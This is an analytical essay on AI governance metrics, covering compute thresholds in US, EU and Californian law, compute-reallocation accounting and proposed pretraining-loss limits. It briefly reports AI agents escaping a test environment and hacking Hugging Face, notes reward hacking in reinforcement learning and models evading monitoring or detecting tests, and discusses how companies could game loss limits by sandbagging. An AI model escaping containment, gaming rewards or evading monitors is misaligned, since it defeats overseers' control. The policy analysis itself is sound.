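*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, contains an early proposal for a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. An appendix offers the figure as an example of a simple cutoff for models that might have dangerous capabilities. Anderljung worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit research organisation. At least seven of the two dozen authors worked for AI developers or their large investors, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Cohere. Others came from universities, think tanks and a law firm.

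Three months later, President Biden's executive order on AI used the same number, requiring developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP until the Commerce Department set a better definition. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, notes that the order had a second trigger, for data centres above a certain capacity, and that President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The order gave no source for its number, so a link to the paper is plausible but unproven.

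Outsiders estimated at the time that training GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had taken around 2×10^25 FLOP. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP therefore exempted every model known to exist, which suited the developers. It was also a sensible starting point if the aim was to prepare for more capable models without burdening current ones. No public record shows which consideration mattered more.

The European Union set its threshold ten times lower. Under Article 51 of its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and GPT-4 and similar models qualified immediately. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Caputo expects the number to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because a regulator with few staff needs a definite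 cutoff. The final law kept this threshold despite the lobbying that Wei and colleagues' interviewees described.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, returned to the 10^26 threshold. Its heavier duties apply only to developers whose company-wide annual revenue also exceeds $500 million (MultiState, 2025). An analysis for the California Assembly shows that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. These changes are evidence of pressure towards weaker rules, though the compute threshold did not change. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26.

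The number seems to have come more from agreement within a small policy community that included company employees than from a company dictating it. But the European threshold shows that governments had a workable alternative at the time.

### Who wrote the counting rules

The American order set its threshold without saying which operations counted. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training, which, according to its recitals, covers everything meant to improve the model before release, including pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training text written by another model). SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The example model's post-training therefore counts under both laws. But SB 53 does not mention synthetic data, and it is unclear whether "reinforcement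 learning" includes the compute used to generate attempts that the developer later discards.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and in 2024 the Forum published a brief on measuring training compute. The companies with the most to gain from a narrow count were therefore offering guidance on how to count before regulators had offered any. The subject was a natural one for them because nobody else had direct experience measuring training runs of that size.

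The Commission's own guidelines, published in July 2025, accept either the formula or the hardware method and allow an error of up to 30 percent. A developer that estimates 8×10^24 FLOP can be within the permitted error even if the true figure is 1.04×10^25, which is above the threshold. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

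A public body wrote detailed rules for counting training compute within two years, which weakens the claim that only developers have the skill to write them. But it still depends on developers for the data. Under the AI Act, developers must record the training compute of their general-purpose models and give the figure to the Commission's AI Office on request, so European regulators can learn figures that the public cannot.

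No counting rule of this kind covers compute that developers use after training. Newer "reasoning" models work through a problem at length before answering, and giving them more time often improves the answer without adding to the training count. Caputo warned in January 2025 that the Act's wording would have to stretch "quite far" to cover the real source of such a model's abilities.

### Whom the thresholds favour

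Thresholds mostly protect small developers from compliance costs. The $2 million audit in the earlier example would add 1.4 percent to the cost of a $140 million training run. On the same assumptions, a 10^25 run costs about $14 million, and the audit would add 14 percent. Developers below the threshold pay nothing and know immediately that the law does not apply to them, whereas a rule based on capability tests might require all developers to pay for tests to find out whether the law covers them. Caputo counts this among the virtues of thresholds, since it keeps the burden on a few companies that can bear it.

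Developers and users of open models, whose parameters anyone can download, objected anyway, mainly to SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. The bill held the original developer responsible for versions that other people made by fine-tuning, as long as the fine-tuning used less than 3×10^25 FLOP. A company can monitor or withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but not one whose parameters it has published. Start-ups that build on open models were exempt, but they feared that the large developers would stop releasing such models.

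This was a reasonable complaint about the duties attached to the threshold. It is weaker evidence that the threshold protects incumbents, because one of the main objectors was Meta, one of the world's largest companies. The burden the bill placed on developers depended more on how they released their models than on their size. Eight of California's representatives in Congress also intervened in the debate over the bill, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered.

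Sara Hooker, then head of research at Cohere's non-profit laboratory, made the technical version of this argument in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Small models regularly outperform much larger ones from a few years before. Better data, training on the outputs of stronger models and longer reasoning when the model is used all improve capability without adding much training compute. Hooker concluded that fixed thresholds were likely to fail, and suggested thresholds that adjust as the field changes and an index that combines several indicators of risk.

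Hooker, who wrote one of the best-known attacks on compute thresholds, also co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, the paper that floated 10^26. Her employer's interest is hard to determine. Cohere trained smaller models than OpenAI did, so a high threshold probably didn't cover it, while an index of risk might have.

The standard reply is that compute was only meant to be a first filter, which picks out models to test for danger. It is acceptable for the filter to catch harmless models, because the tests will clear them, but it is much less useful if it misses dangerous ones. If nobody updates the threshold, it will miss a growing number of capable models as algorithms improve, and cover more small companies as computing gets cheaper.

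Compute thresholds have become less effective because developers learned to get much more capability from each computing operation. Caputo had expected the thresholds to fail because pretraining would run out of data and stop producing gains, but pretraining loss, the average error in predicting the next piece of text, fell faster in 2026 than before at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026

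Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. Kaplan (2026) disclosed this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December, and McCandlish announced it on social media the same day. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion, backslashN (2026) reports that McCandlish clarified that the figure includes post-training, so the counting rule that let the example model escape does not explain these models' low compute.

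Kaplan attributes the low numbers to algorithmic progress and argues that training compute has become a much poorer guide to capability than pretraining loss, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the article, relays a stronger prediction that, as research becomes more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one run, even if it did not limit the speed of its internal research.

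Without the disclosure, outsiders could see how much Anthropic spent but not how much went into any one model. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A $140 million training run is about 1.4 percent of that, so outsiders could not tell from the total whether Anthropic had done no runs above the threshold, one, or dozens.

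Outsiders had tried to estimate training compute from indirect evidence. Vladimir Nesov, who took part in the LessWrong discussion, had guessed from likely prices, profit margins and chip speeds that the Opus 4 models used about 3×10^26 FLOP. If those models are among the ones below 10^26, which Nesov now thinks probable, the guess was at least three times too high. One difficulty is that chips perform low-precision arithmetic much faster than high-precision arithmetic, but a FLOP counts the same in either. An outsider who knew exactly which chips had run and for how long, but not at what precision, could still get the total wrong by a factor of two or more. Nesov is a careful estimator, so the size of the correction suggests that a regulator could not have drawn up a reliable list of covered models from public information.

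Anthropic's disclosure named no models and gave no individual figures, and nobody outside the company has checked the claim. Anthropic said only "most," so some runs may have been larger, and Nesov suspects that its strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more compute. Under SB 53, a developer with enough revenue and one model above the compute threshold must publish a safety framework, so the law may still cover Anthropic. But a developer can release any individual model below the threshold without the transparency report that a frontier model requires.

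Anthropic endorsed a threshold that exempted many of its own models, which could suggest capture, but the rest of the record is more favourable to the company. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), another Chinese news report, recounts McCandlish's explanation that Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53. In June 2026 it began recommending 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company thinks it trains more efficiently than they do. He admits that Anthropic cannot see their figures, so nobody can yet confirm this.

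Even so, Anthropic recommended the lower threshold in June but did not publish the fact that best supported it until December. For those six months, legislators had the recommendation but did not know how many models the existing threshold failed to cover. McCandlish says that developers keep such figures secret for competitive reasons and that publishing them has a downside. That is probably true, and it is also an example of information capture without bad faith. The public learned of the gap in coverage only when the company that held the data decided the matter was important enough to disclose it.

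The hole's effect so far is less clear. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. McCandlish blames reliance on the 10^26 compute threshold for SB 53's failure to cover the incident. According to Pho, the state's position is that the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. SB 53 has thresholds for both the model's size and the harm done, and the state could have meant either, so a lower compute threshold might not have changed the result.

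### How a threshold can change

Both the European and Californian laws allow for revision. The Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold as technology changes. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise on redefining the scope of the state's law, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

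A fairly small group of people advises states on such questions. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and 11 others, treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape Californian policy for years, and notes that the companies hold much of the relevant expertise. By the time it appeared, one member of its writing group had moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI. The report discloses both moves, and neither proves that anything in it is slanted. But if people with this expertise often go to work for developers, a state will struggle to keep staff who can set the threshold without the developers' help.

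A review that California published in November 2026 recommends state-set baseline standards for all AI companies, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Mandatory standards would go further than adjusting a threshold and would take the choice away from the companies. Depending on how much the baseline demands, they could also remove the protection for small developers, which has been the best argument for thresholds.

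Another option is to regulate by company instead of by model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), suggesting a company's total spending on AI research as a possible trigger. Anthropic's disclosure makes this option look more attractive. Kaplan thinks compute remains perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers use enormous amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company-wide account includes the experiments behind a finished model, which a count for that model alone omits.

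### Anthropic's account of its own compute

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measures: the share of AI research that AI itself carries out, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. It also gave a snapshot of all three from inside Anthropic. The proposal came days after the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier development.

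A developer that claims to be slowing down should be spending a smaller share of its computing power on making models more capable, and the compute measure is meant to check this. The claim is easy to make, but moving thousands of chips from research to other work is expensive. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic also considers compute among the "most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Chips sit in known buildings, draw measurable amounts of power and appear on invoices.

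That is a good reason to trust the total, but a weaker one to trust how it is divided, because an invoice does not show whether a chip was used to train a stronger model or to test a safety technique. Someone has to define the categories and assign each job to one. In September Anthropic did both, and it also produced the figures. It said it planned to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor these and other measures, with access comparable to that of its own risk staff. OpenAI has since promised to admit embedded evaluators too.

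Publishing the method was still useful because other companies could copy it and critics could criticize it. Anthropic did not have to publish anything. But a company that designs the first account of this kind decides what a normal one looks like, and it will tend to choose categories it already has records for.

### The design by Dean and Larsen

Two months later, Dean and Larsen (2026) published a much more detailed outside design, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. It starts from a log of every job that runs on the company's chips, measured in GPU-hours (one hour of use of one AI chip). A typical entry might show that a named researcher used 96,000 GPU-hours on a certain type of chip to run a training program on a certain dataset. For jobs that serve customers, the entries instead include details such as which model answered, how many tokens it processed and whether the conversation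 will be used for training. The log also records which internal AI agent started which research job.

The company then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. The conversion ratio can change the share of compute attributed to research. Suppose a company uses 100 million H100-hours to serve customers and 40 million hours on newer chips for research. If a newer chip counts as 2.5 H100s, research takes 50 percent of the total. If it counts as 2, research takes 44 percent. The right ratio depends on the kind of work, so there may be no single correct one. Dean and Larsen would make companies publish the ratios they use, which would at least let readers redo the calculation.

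Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into work that improves capabilities and work that does not. Dean and Larsen count anything with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety. A project to make a model follow complicated instructions more reliably would count, although a company could honestly describe it as safety research. They admit they have no crisp definition, but think the exact wording matters little as long as a company cannot get large capability gains from work it classifies as something else. That goal seems right, but the difficulty then becomes deciding which gains are large.

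In their hypothetical example of a company that is not pacing, 64 percent of compute goes to capabilities research and 2 percent to customer conversations that the company later trains on. Serving other customers takes 19 percent, and the rest goes to safeguards, other research and idle chips. In their example with pacing, capabilities research falls to 20 percent and serving customers rises to 51 percent. This shift shows that such a scheme would be easiest for a developer with customers waiting for capacity, which could sell the chips' time and lose little. A developer with few customers would have to leave expensive hardware idle or rent it out.

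The company would publish its account regularly, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and short descriptions of about 30 projects from the non-capabilities category. It would pick these projects at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to its compute. If a tenth of the compute in that category belonged to capabilities work, the chance that all 30 descriptions would miss it would be about 4 percent. If the mislabelled share were a fiftieth, the chance would be about 55 percent. The sample therefore guards against large-scale relabelling if the descriptions are honest and the reader knows enough to recognise capabilities work.

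### Attacks on the accounts and the 6 percent estimate

Dean and Larsen do not think this basic version could verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to cheat. They list at least seven attacks. Most occur between running a job and recording it, when a company might leave work out of the log or enter it wrongly. They single out two attacks, using external compute and misclassifying capabilities work, as possible without an explicit lie.

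External compute is work run on chips outside the account. A developer might, for example, buy training data that a contractor generated on its own hardware. This can happen without any employee lying. If managers reward teams for keeping the capabilities figure low, the teams will find suppliers, and researchers will describe borderline projects in whichever way causes less trouble. The German banks' low default estimates may have arisen in much the same way. Dean and Larsen want companies to state explicitly that they are doing neither, and to do so where false reports are punished. They suggest starting with the safety framework that SB 53 requires and moving later to financial disclosures or a dedicated law.

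With stronger auditing, they argue, the error could fall to about 6 percent even if a company tries to cheat. No company has yet run the full system under those conditions, so this figure is a forecast. If it means 6 percent of all the company's compute, a developer that reports using 20 percent for capabilities research might really be using 26 percent, almost a third more. That would be accurate enough to confirm a fall from 66 percent to 20 percent, but not to enforce a limit of 22 percent.

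Percentages also don't show growth in a company's total compute. You finds that Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year. If its usable compute grew at that rate, a company that cut capabilities work from 66 percent of its compute to 20 percent would be back at its original amount of capabilities compute in about ten months, while still reporting 20 percent. A reader therefore needs the total as well as the shares. Outsiders can help check that total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the group estimates the compute that five large developers use, including capacity that they rent. If a company's account added up to much less than Epoch AI's estimate, outsiders would have reason to ask about missing chips. Neither accounting method measures improvements in algorithms. If those improvements have dominated recent gains, a small research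 budget may still produce rapid progress.

The two designs leave different decisions to the company. For its own measure, Anthropic chose the categories, sorted the work and decided what to publish. Dean and Larsen set the categories, the contents of the log and the sampling rules in advance. Under their design, the company would still build the logging system, train the classifiers, choose the chip ratios and estimate how much hardware stood idle. It would also have to classify some customers' jobs without seeing them, because it keeps no transcripts under certain contracts. An auditor would check all this, but would rely on records the company had made.

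The outside design is also a partial answer to the argument from expertise, because Dean and Larsen had the skill to write a detailed specification without access to any company's logs. But they could not learn from public information whether their categories fit the jobs a real developer runs, or how often two honest reviewers would disagree about how to classify a job. They could learn both from a trial on a few weeks of real logs, which only a developer can allow.

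An outside review of a related measure shows what outsiders might be able to report afterwards. In autumn 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with unusually deep access to the company. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states METR's main conclusions about risk freely. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that this had happened and to describe roughly what was missing. Much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation, so readers had to trust METR's reading of material they could not see.

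## Pretraining loss as a shared limit on AI development

Compute accounts describe what a company puts into its research. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed instead measuring a result, which was how well a model predicts text at the end of pretraining. He released this figure for 13 OpenAI models and suggested that frontier developers agree on limits they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Twelve days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's figures and three objections.

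No law relies on pretraining loss, and the limits would start as a voluntary standard. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, linked the idea to the safety standards developers have promised in an accord with the White House, so the choice of measure could affect more than the two companies.

### Loss and perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Do the same for every other token, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

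L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the actual first token, and N is the number of tokens. L is the pretraining loss, also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity, measured in nats. Perplexity is e^L, so a limit on one is also a limit on the other.

Suppose the model gave "really" a probability of 0.25, "like" 0.8 and "chocolate" 0.5. The negative logarithms are 1.39, 0.22 and 0.69. The loss is their average, 0.77, and the perplexity is about 2.15, so the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing between slightly more than two equally likely tokens each time.

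Pachocki argues for this measure on the grounds that most methods in modern AI draw on abilities a model acquired by learning to predict text. Ordinary benchmarks also stop being useful quickly, because models soon get nearly everything right, whereas loss has stayed on the same scale for years. In tests on earlier language models, perplexity predicted behaviour better than model size or training compute did.

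### The proposed limits

OpenAI measured its models on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German account of the post, gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Current models are below 0.8, and a newer one is at about 0.76. When OpenAI's researchers switched to that newer model, solutions to long-open mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027, and doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up. He expects further capabilities to emerge between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know which, or whether anyone is testing for them.

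Under the proposal, an industry standard would name a first limit and a concrete milestone that developers must reach before crossing it, and another limit would follow. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The limits would be based on perplexity "and other measurements", which he did not specify.

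Pachocki himself named four weaknesses of this measure: companies' figures are hard to compare, loss doesn't measure performance on particular tasks, it leaves out what post-training adds, and nobody knows how low it can go. No model can predict text perfectly, because writers and programmers make choices that the earlier text doesn't determine. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code were 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error. If it were 0.30, the same fall would remove only 17 percent. A limit of 0.68 could therefore allow a modest improvement or a very large one.

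### Why losses per token cannot be compared

Before a model reads a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, and each company has its own. Splitting the same text into more pieces makes each piece easier to guess, so the loss per token falls even if the model is no better at predicting the text as a whole. The fix is to add up the loss over the whole text and divide by its length in bytes, which is the same for everyone:

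bits per byte = (N × L) / (B × ln 2)

B is the number of bytes, and dividing by ln 2 converts nats to bits. Suppose two models read the same 1,000 bytes.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250 | 320 |
| Loss per token | 0.90 nats | 0.72 nats |
| Total loss | 225 nats | 230.4 nats |
| Bits per byte | 0.325 | 0.332 |

Model B has the lower loss per token but is the worse predictor. A limit of 0.75 nats per token would stop B's developer but let A's continue.

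On the day of the proposal, David Manheim objected in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) that a naive limit on loss per token would bind Anthropic sooner, because its tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, who work at OpenAI, quickly replied that the idea was not a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokenizers was not hard.

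Their arithmetic is right. With the token counts in the table, a limit of 0.70 for A's tokenizer corresponds to 0.547 for B's. Manheim still objected that people trying in good faith to write a common rule would not leave others to explain why it needs adjusting to be fair. Whoever publishes first sets the default unit, and everyone else has to argue against it. In this case one short post was enough, because the slant was easy to see and the people who noticed it understood tokenizers.

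Even when loss is measured per byte, someone has to choose the text. Suppose company A's model scores 0.30 bits per byte on code and 0.60 on ordinary prose, while company B's scores 0.34 and 0.55. On an equal mixture, B is slightly ahead, at 0.445 against 0.450. If code makes up three quarters of the mixture, A is ahead, at 0.375 against 0.393. Both mixtures would be reasonable, but the choice decides which company reaches the limit first. OpenAI's data comes entirely from its own code, which makes sense for tracking its own models but would be a strange choice for testing every company's models.

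### The faster fall since February 2026

Despite those problems, one company's figures over time can show how its pace has changed. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR two days after their release. They fitted two straight lines to the losses, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken OpenAI almost three years at the old rate but would take less than five months at the new one. A limit at the top of Pachocki's window could therefore bind OpenAI soon.

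The evidence for this striking acceleration comes from few models and from measurements that outsiders cannot repeat. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI acknowledged having only a small amount of held-out data. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change. If the newer tokenizer splits code into fewer tokens, an uncorrected curve would understate early progress and make the later acceleration look sharper. The tokenizer change would not explain the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed tokenizers again.

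Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. Only OpenAI can make this plot, which would help separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods.

GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar pretraining losses, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and is far more capable. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. A limit set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed nearly everything else OpenAI released before GPT-5.3.

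### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and in return published Anthropic's loss curve, which runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models. Anthropic measured the losses with its own data and code, so readers can compare the shape of its curve with OpenAI's but not the absolute loss values.

Kaplan's main objection is that loss does not record what reinforcement learning adds. The evidence comes largely from OpenAI's own models. Kaplan set their losses beside their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. These are the figures as reported by Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and in a table in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026):

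| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against pretraining losses below 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three of Anthropic's own models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss indicates a likely minimum for a model's capabilities but no maximum.

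The scores come from Anthropic's own index, but the conclusion hardly depends on how Anthropic built it. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 is 22 points, and Pachocki had already conceded that step-by-step reasoning greatly improves capability without lowering loss. Researchers at Google DeepMind had also shown in January that lower perplexity does not always mean a better model, as KIberblick points out. Pretraining still matters, however. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o, and Pachocki regards GPT-4's level of loss as the starting point for the reasoning models that followed. Four data points are too few to settle the main open question about the proposal, which is whether post-training can keep improving a model indefinitely without better pretraining.

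Kaplan also objects that a developer can shift the figure by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. The last objection is that if developers may not lower the loss, they will try to get more out of reinforcement learning, perhaps by giving smaller pretrained models much heavier post-training. Kaplan thinks this could be less safe because reinforcement learning rewards results, and a model can learn to get the reward in ways its developer never intended.

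Nobody has tried limiting pretraining loss, so the shift towards reinforcement learning is a prediction. It is plausible, since cigarette companies focused on ventilated filters once tar was defined by smoking-machine measurements. The danger of such a shift is less certain. oaoage reports that Kaplan described the evidence as preliminary and circumstantial. Pachocki expects lower loss to make current methods of auditing models less reliable and to make models more aware of being tested. Better pretraining and heavier post-training both carry risks, and neither scientist has shown which is worse.

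Faisal's headline exaggerates the disagreement by presenting Anthropic as rejecting OpenAI's limit outright. Pachocki had asked for limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and Kaplan presents the drawbacks as problems a complete system would have to address. Kaplan would share loss data but add a capability score taken after post-training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how far AI is speeding up AI research. They still disagree about how central loss should be.

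### Does each measure suit its proposer?

A loss limit arguably suits OpenAI. It leaves post-training unrestricted, and OpenAI was the first to make large gains from reinforcement learning for reasoning. A naive version would restrict Anthropic first, and the test data is OpenAI's own. Manheim also noticed that accounts friendly to OpenAI quickly supported the idea and defended it at length, though that shows little more than enthusiasm.

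But OpenAI's staff accepted the tokenizer adjustment the same day. Publishing the losses also put the company at a disadvantage, because rivals learned how its pretraining was going. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published losses on the same text, so outsiders can't tell which of them a fairly adjusted limit would stop first, and the suspicion that the measure favours OpenAI is untested.

Anthropic's preferred measures raise a similar suspicion. Kaplan's list includes AI's share of AI research and the oversight of AI agents, which were already in Anthropic's September proposal. Anthropic also maintains the version of the capability index that Kaplan used. If Anthropic's advantage lies in efficient pretraining, as its co-founder Sam McCandlish believes, a loss limit would hurt it more than most other developers.

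However, a limit on the original Epoch index, which Anthropic does not control, would probably stop Anthropic at least as soon as OpenAI. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist compared the companies on that index and found that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, and that Anthropic is now improving faster. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's acceleration is the same boost from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had earlier. If so, a limit that leaves reinforcement learning unrestricted no longer favours OpenAI in particular. In late November, Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks, citing concern about AI improving itself. That would be odd for a company whose main aim was to keep pretraining unrestricted.

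Neither company's conduct comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. No policy has shifted, and there is no sign that either scientist chose a measure to disadvantage the other. Both also volunteered facts that weakened their own side's case. Pachocki listed the proposal's flaws, and Kaplan included Anthropic's models among the examples of what loss leaves out.

The evidence of information capture is stronger. Both companies had tracked these losses for years while the public argued about the pace of AI without seeing them. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin suspects that the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's assessment in early November included loss figures, but says he has no inside information. On 30 November Mowshowitz publicly called on Anthropic to release its losses. Kaplan did so four days later, describing the release as a response in kind to OpenAI's. Anthropic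 seems to have released its losses because a competitor had, and other companies may need more persuading.

### Gaming and unused progress

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, analysed a simple version of the proposal, in which developers stop training models with lower perplexity for at least a few months. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) judge that it would help, but less than other ways of slowing development. Larsen also co-wrote the compute-reallocation design, so outsiders can have a preferred measure too.

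Their first concern is that companies could game the limit. A model that gives zero probability to every token containing the letter Z could still be extremely capable. But if one of those tokens occurs in the test text, the negative logarithm of its probability is infinite, and so is the model's average loss. Anyone would notice this trick, but subtler ones probably exist. A loss limit gives companies a reason to make their models look worse than they are, which is generally easier than making them look better, as cheating on most tests requires.

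Larsen and colleagues propose that technical auditors read the pretraining algorithms and datasets. The auditors might also train the model briefly to bring out abilities that the company had hidden. Some cases would still be unclear, because a company might have good technical reasons for a change that also raises the measured loss, such as training its models to predict several tokens at once or changing its tokenizer.

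Opinions differ on how serious the problem is. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, thinks it must be easy to raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities a company cares about. Manheim agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be easy, but thinks most other plausible measures are even easier to game. Outsiders could test how easy such sabotage is by trying to raise an open model's loss on a fixed text and seeing how much its benchmark scores fall. They wouldn't need help from OpenAI or Anthropic.

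The other concern is that companies would keep inventing better training methods while the limit was in force. They could not use these methods in a frontier run, but they could save them for later. If the limit then ended, or one company broke it, capabilities might jump almost to where they would have been without the limit. Someone could also steal the methods and use them elsewhere. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic raised the same problem.

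Larsen and colleagues point out that almost every proposal for slowing AI has this flaw. For example, a company that moved chips away from research could move them back. They also think a loss limit would store up somewhat less progress than a limit on general capability, because developers could keep using improvements in post-training. But leaving post-training unrestricted is also the loss limit's biggest gap. They find it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. In that case, a loss limit would cause little delay unless other restrictions accompanied it.

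Larsen and colleagues still support the limit because they think even a temporary delay has value, and that amending a first standard would be easier than creating one. The history of the cigarette test is a reason not to rely on later amendment. The Federal Trade Commission also had a simple first standard that it could have improved, but left it unchanged for four decades.

### Who could run the test

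Of the four things outsiders might lack, data is the main obstacle here. A pretrained model exists only on its developer's computers, and customers use a version that has already gone through post-training. Outsiders can learn the pretrained model's loss only if the developer runs the test or gives an evaluator access.

Many more people have the skill to design the test. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could make a shared dataset for all frontier developers fairly easily. Public test sets for loss already exist, including one that covers 546 domains of English and code. The test would also cost little to run. Running 100 million tokens through the previous section's 400-billion-parameter example model would take 8×10^19 FLOP, about a millionth of its pretraining compute.

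An independent body could therefore collect the text, decide the mixture of code and prose, and give each company a program that reports the total loss in bits per byte. It would have to keep the text secret, because a company that saw it in advance could train its model to do badly on it and so stay clear of the limit, whereas with an ordinary benchmark the company would train its model to do well. The risk of deliberately poor results is another reason not to use a developer's own codebase.

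Developers would still have useful advice to give. Their researchers probably know better than anyone which small changes to training raise the loss without doing much harm to the model. Auditors would want a list of these changes, and developers could provide it without having any say in the verdict.

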